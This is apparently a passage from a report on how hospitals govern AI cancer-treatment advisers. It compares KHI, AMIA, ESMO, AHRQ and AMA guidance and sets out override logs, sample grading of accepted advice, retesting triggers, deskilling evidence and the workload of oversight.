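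She also shouldn't add details from his record to his chatbot conversation. Temsah and colleagues warn clinicians against entering identifiable information into public language models that their institution hasn't approved. The patient may share his own details, but Pew found that a quarter of people who use chatbots for health would be not too or not at all comfortable doing so. Advice based on an incomplete history can be badly wrong.

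A hospital could invite patients to send in their chatbot's advice, along with the questions they asked it, a day or two before the appointment. A nurse could then add any new symptoms or wishes to the patient's record, and the oncologist could check the suggested treatment in advance. That would leave the half hour for discussing the choice. Whether the suggestion came from a chatbot, the hospital's software or a relative, the oncologist should tell the patient if the treatment would work for him, what side effects it would have and how much time it would take.

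## How a hospital checks that its rules work

A hospital's rules on an AI treatment adviser can stop working without anyone noticing. The vendor changes the software, staff get used to it, and clinicians routinely enter "clinical judgment" as their reason for overriding its advice. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of American health systems had an AI steering committee but only 10% kept an automated inventory of the AI tools in use.

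### Who approves an adviser and who can withdraw it

The Kansas Health Institute, a nonprofit research organization, published a policy template for hospitals in August 2026. Its *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) puts AI treatment recommendations in the highest of three risk tiers. A department that wants such a tool must describe its purpose, the patient data it needs and the evidence that it works. Clinical, IT and compliance leaders and a final authority, such as the chief executive, must then approve the tool in writing.

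The chief medical officer can suspend a tool immediately if its performance declines or it endangers patients. The IT director can also suspend a tool immediately over a security problem but must tell the chief medical officer within 24 hours. Permanently retiring a high-risk tool requires the chief medical officer's written authorization.

Under this template, a hospital approves a whole tool at once. That suits a program that does one job, but a treatment adviser may deserve trust when planning first treatment for colorectal cancer and very little when advising on second-line treatment for stomach cancer. The hospital should therefore give the adviser a separate entry in its register for each cancer, stage and line of treatment, showing the level of trust, the version tested and the date. The lead specialist for that cancer should be able to restrict its use the same day. Lifting the restriction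 should require a new test and the committee's agreement.

Before approving anything, the committee should see the local test results for each patient group, with their uncertainty intervals. AHRQ also advises hospitals to ask vendors for validation data and known ways the product fails. It would help to have a measure of how the hospital's own clinicians respond to wrong advice, a contract that requires notice before updates, and an estimate of how many minutes each patient will take.

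Small hospitals often can't run a local test. KHI tells them to ask whether the vendor has tested the product in places like theirs and to write down the answer, even if it is "not tested". That entry helps the next reader of the register, but it is no reason to trust the product. These hospitals should start at low trust or use test results from a similar hospital that has the same version.

KHI also covers software the hospital never bought, such as a doctor's own paid ChatGPT or Claude account. Such an account counts as an unapproved tool, which she may use only for low-risk tasks that involve no patient information. She could ask it to summarize a public guideline but not to plan treatment for the man with stomach cancer. KHI acknowledges that policy alone often fails to detect such use.

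### What the main guidance leaves open

*Proposed Policy Positions*, from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), divides human oversight into four "loops": design, clinical use, governance and learning. The governance loop covers who approves a tool and on what evidence. The learning loop covers who watches for declining performance, who manages updates and who is responsible when the model changes. AMIA argues that having a clinician check the output isn't enough, because she has limited information about the system. It also wants people to review a system's explanations, so a second AI model could not be the only check.

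The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) convened 20 experts between November 2024 and February 2025. They used a Delphi process, commenting and voting in rounds until they reached a consensus. The resulting paper, *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (2025), separates tools for patients, tools for clinicians and systems that run in the background. A treatment adviser is a tool for clinicians, and ESMO calls for such tools to be systematically validated, transparent and continuously monitored.

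| Guidance | When to consult | How far to trust | Who decides | Telling patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KHI | Trained, authorized staff only; which patients is open | Evidence before purchase; no pass mark | The clinician, with a named contact for suspected errors | Yes, if AI materially influences treatment |
| AMIA | Open | Validation and monitoring; no pass mark | A person; no procedure for disagreements | Open for advice only clinicians see |
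| ESMO (abstract) | Open | Validation and monitoring; no pass mark | Human oversight; no procedure | Transparency; no details |
| AHRQ (on diagnosis) | Left to staff training | Accuracy for each patient group; no pass mark | Open | Yes; how and when is open |

The largest gap is that none of the four sets a pass mark. All four call for evidence that a tool works, but a committee could follow any of them and still approve a tool whose plans graders accept 70% of the time. National bodies have some reason not to set a threshold, since the right one depends on what care the patient would otherwise get, but the hospital still has to choose one.

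Some guidance also conflicts with using an adviser where it could help most. AMA policy calls for a qualified human to be involved in decisions influenced by AI, and defines that person as a physician able to "independently provide the same medical service without the aid of AI". KHI similarly warns that clinicians may be unable to oversee a tool whose work they can't evaluate. Read strictly, this guidance would stop a generalist from choosing chemotherapy with an adviser's help, although generalists have the most to gain from it. The rule makes sense where the hospital can phone an oncologist, who can then be the qualified human. Where it can't, the rule may leave the patient with a generalist and no adviser.

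### The override log

A log that contains only overrides can't show how often clinicians followed bad advice. The hospital should therefore create an entry every time someone consults the adviser, and have the software fill in as much as possible. An entry for the man with stomach cancer might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case type | Stomach cancer, stage IV, second-line, age 71 |
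| Clinician | Oncologist who specializes in this cancer |
| Plan before seeing the advice | Single drug |
| Advice and software version | Two-drug combination ranked first, version 4.2 |
| Treatment given | Single drug (override) |
| Reason | Patient's preference; breathless on the stairs |
| Outcome | Day 30: no unplanned admission. Month 6: to be completed |

If clinicians choose their reason for each override from a short menu, the hospital can count how often each reason occurs. The menu can list a missing fact, a different view of the risks, the patient's preference, an unavailable drug, and unsafe advice, with one line of free text for details. If clinicians choose "missing fact" for 40% of overrides, the hospital should fix its data entry before it blames the software.

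The hospital can also use the log to calculate how well clinicians use the advice. Suppose that in 120 of 600 entries the clinician's first plan differed from the adviser's, and specialists grade both plans in all 120. In 40 cases only the adviser's plan is acceptable, and the clinician switched to it in 26, a relative AI reliance of 65%. In 30 cases only the clinician's plan is acceptable, and the clinician kept it in 21, a relative self-reliance of 70%. The advice improved 26 decisions and made nine worse, so 17 more of the 600 patients got an acceptable plan. Specialists don't have to grade the other 480 cases, because matching plans are either both acceptable or both unacceptable.

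Clinicians often override advice for frail patients, so comparing survival after overrides with survival after acceptance would mislead, as it did in the Watson studies. The outcome column is more useful for finding individual cases to examine, such as a patient who had a severe side effect within a month.

Staff should also report serious harm through the hospital's ordinary incident reporting system. AHRQ suggests adding categories for AI, because a plausible but wrong recommendation may not fit the existing ones. For alerts, KHI calls for a report both when an AI output may have contributed to harm and when a clinician's failure to act on one contributed to it. A hospital should apply the same rule to treatment advice, so that it collects evidence of harm from ignoring the advice as well as from following it.

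KHI also wants clinicians to be able to override alerts without penalty, and wants the chief medical officer to review the pattern of overrides. Those aims conflict if a doctor's annual appraisal includes her override rate. Reporting the rates by cancer type rather than by doctor avoids most of the problem.

### Why a low override rate can mislead

Two hypothetical hospitals each use an AI adviser for 600 patients a year, and clinicians at each hospital override it 30 times, or 5%. This low rate may mean that the adviser is very good or that clinicians have stopped checking it. To find out, each hospital has specialists grade all 30 overrides and a random sample of 60 of the 570 cases in which clinicians gave the recommended treatment.

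| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 30 of 600 | 30 of 600 |
| Overrides in which the advice was unacceptable | 20 | 20 |
| Unacceptable treatments in the sample of 60 | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated unacceptable treatments among all 570 | 19 | 114 |
| Share of bad advice that clinicians caught | 20 of 39 (51%) | 20 of 134 (15%) |

The overrides look identical at the two hospitals, and only the sample of accepted advice shows how they differ. Hospital A has a good adviser and clinicians who catch about half its mistakes. Hospital B's adviser is much worse, and its clinicians accept most of the bad advice.

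These estimates are rough because the samples are small. The 95% interval for the share of accepted cases with unacceptable treatments is 1% to 11% at Hospital A and 12% to 32% at Hospital B. If Hospital A needs a more precise figure, it should grade more accepted cases, since it has already graded every override.

Hospital B's next step depends on the plans its clinicians wrote before they saw the advice. Suppose in seven of the 12 bad cases the clinician had written an acceptable plan and then abandoned it. Those are failures of reliance, and the hospital could respond by adding warnings or telling clinicians to trust the adviser less. In the other five, the clinician's plan matched the adviser's from the start. Those are false confirmations, and trusting the adviser less would not have helped those patients. The specialists would have to find out what both the clinicians and the adviser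 had missed, perhaps a recent trial, and tell everyone who treats that cancer.

The 90 gradings at each hospital would take 30 hours a year if two specialists each spent ten minutes on every case.

### Meetings to review patients

*Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (Gold, 2026), a proposal to the AMA in April 2026, would have had the association recommend regular physician-led meetings, for example weekly, biweekly or monthly. The physicians would review every patient whose care involved AI recommendations, not just a sample, to see how each had fared since the last meeting. They would also discuss proposed treatments and any delayed effects of earlier care.

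The AMA did not adopt the proposed meetings. A committee of its medical staff section heard strong support for the idea but removed the meeting schedule, according to the *Preliminary Report of the Organized Medical Staff Section Reference Committee* (2026). The committee worried about requiring "yet another meeting" and noted that many hospitals were already setting up AI committees. It proposed physician reviews of all AI recommendations that affect patient care. When the proposal reached the House of Delegates in June as Resolution 248, it called for physician reviews of all AI tools and applications.

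Some testimony there warned that reviewing every tool could be impractical. The AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026), a preliminary record of the votes, shows that the House replaced "reviews of all" with the looser "oversight of". The adopted text recommends that physicians oversee AI tools but does not call for meetings or case-by-case review. Under a 2024 AMA policy described in HealthExec's *Medical staff must have a say in what AI is adopted*, physicians should also have a say before a hospital buys any AI tool.

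Gold's version had an advantage because a review of every patient would include false confirmations, which would never come up in a meeting about overrides. But if six physicians each spent five minutes per patient on 600 patients a year, they would spend 300 hours in total. Weekly discussions would also often come too early, because it can take months to learn whether a cancer treatment has worked.

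The original proposal is reasonable for a hospital that uses an adviser on 30 patients a year, since three physicians could review every case in less than eight hours of combined time. A larger hospital would do better to have one physician examine any serious harm within days, and to hold an hour-long meeting every three months about the graded sample and the log. With six people attending, the meetings would take 24 hours of combined time a year. Those attending should be able to change a level of trust in the register, or the physicians will soon stop coming.

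### When to test again

KHI recommends reviewing the policy every year, and again after a serious incident or a significant change in tools, law or accreditation standards. It also recommends refresher training after a major update. Neither step measures whether the AI's advice is still good. Four events should lead to a new test of that advice.

The hospital should repeat the local test whenever the vendor updates the model, the instructions given to it, or the collection of papers it searches. Vendors may not announce small changes, so someone should also run a fixed set of perhaps 20 cases every month, repeating each case several times because the answers vary.

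When a new guideline comes out, the old test can mislead, because a system that still recommends last year's drug will match last year's grades. The specialists must regrade the affected cases before retesting the system. The lead for each cancer is the natural person to watch for new guidelines, and should restrict the system's use for that cancer until the test is done.

An AI adviser can get worse results when a hospital starts treating different patients, even if the AI hasn't changed. In the earlier example, graders accepted 90% of plans overall but only 60% for patients over 80, who made up 10% of the total. If a new referral agreement raised their share to 30%, the overall rate would fall to about 83%. The log's case-type field would show the shift well before the annual review.

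Suppose the local test suggested that about 1% of the adviser's plans were seriously harmful, and the hospital uses it for 50 patients a month. Three or more harmful plans would then occur by chance in about 1.4% of months, so three in a month is a sensible trigger for repeating the test. The chance of at least one false alarm over 12 months is about 15%, which is tolerable when a false alarm leads only to a repeat test. The hospital shouldn't wait for three if the first has an obvious cause that could recur. For example, if the adviser ignores a recorded drug allergy, the hospital should switch it off that day.

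### Whether clinicians lose skill

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software highlights possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before they started using such software and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

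The doctors were experienced, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. But the study was observational, and the patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from the earlier ones. The centers also did more colonoscopies after the software arrived, 1,382 compared with 795, so fatigue or haste could explain some of the drop. Finding a growth on a moving image also differs from choosing a drug, which an oncologist can do slowly and with a guideline open. The result is a good reason for a hospital to measure its clinicians' skill, but it doesn't establish that treatment advisers erode it.

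Aviation had similar trouble in the 1970s and 1980s, when autopilots shifted pilots from flying to supervising. AHRQ lists missed warnings, too much trust in the automation, and loss of manual skill among the early results. It credits later improvement to more transparent systems, clear responsibility, and training in both human judgment and the automation's limits.

Hospitals now have comparable rules to copy, though there is little evidence for them in medicine. KHI recommends introducing high-risk AI only after a trainee has shown competence without it. For instance, a resident should be able to read a basic chest X-ray unaided before using AI on one. In cancer care, a trainee could plan treatment for a set number of patients alone and discuss the plans with a specialist before getting access to the AI adviser. Qualified oncologists who write a plan before seeing the AI's advice regularly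 practise the skill they might lose.

A hospital can also use those first plans to look for a decline. If specialists grade a random sample each year, a falling share of acceptable plans would be a warning, provided the patients are similar and the graders don't know which year each plan is from. A hospital needs about 200 plans from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, so most hospitals would miss a small decline. A fall could also mean that doctors write their first plans carelessly because they know advice is coming.

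### The added work

Most of the evidence on workload is indirect. In one of the randomized trials described earlier, physicians took longer when they used GPT-4, and in another they took longer when they formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. A separate study linked a higher number of alerts to exhaustion. None of these studies measured the workload from a year of logging, second opinions and review in a cancer clinic.

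A rough budget for a hospital with 600 cancer patients and 120 disagreements gives some idea:

| Task | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Writing a plan before seeing the advice | 15 |
| Completing the log, one minute per patient | 10 |
| Second opinions on disagreements, 20 minutes each | 40 |
| Grading 90 cases, two specialists | 30 |
| Quarterly meetings of six people | 24 |
| **Total** | **119** |

That is about 12 minutes per patient, not counting the time to enter data, read the advice or repeat the local test. In the earlier calculation, a strong adviser added at most about two percentage points to a specialist's accuracy, or 12 better decisions among 600 patients. Each better decision would therefore take about ten hours. For generalists, who gained about 19 points, each would take roughly one hour.

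So a hospital full of specialists may reasonably decide that routine use isn't worth the trouble and keep the adviser for clinicians working outside their field. If it still wants routine use, it could reduce the trouble most by cutting back on second opinions, for example by requiring them only where local tests show that the adviser is usually right when it and a clinician disagree.

KHI recommends reviewing the volume of alerts and clinicians' responses every six months, and taking account of how many staff are actually on duty, since vendors may assume a larger hospital. A cancer clinic could also limit the burden in a similar way, by counting how many minutes the adviser takes and how often it changes a plan, then switching it off for groups whose plans it almost never changes. The clinic should first grade a sample from those groups, because an adviser that never changes a plan may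 be repeating the clinicians' mistakes.
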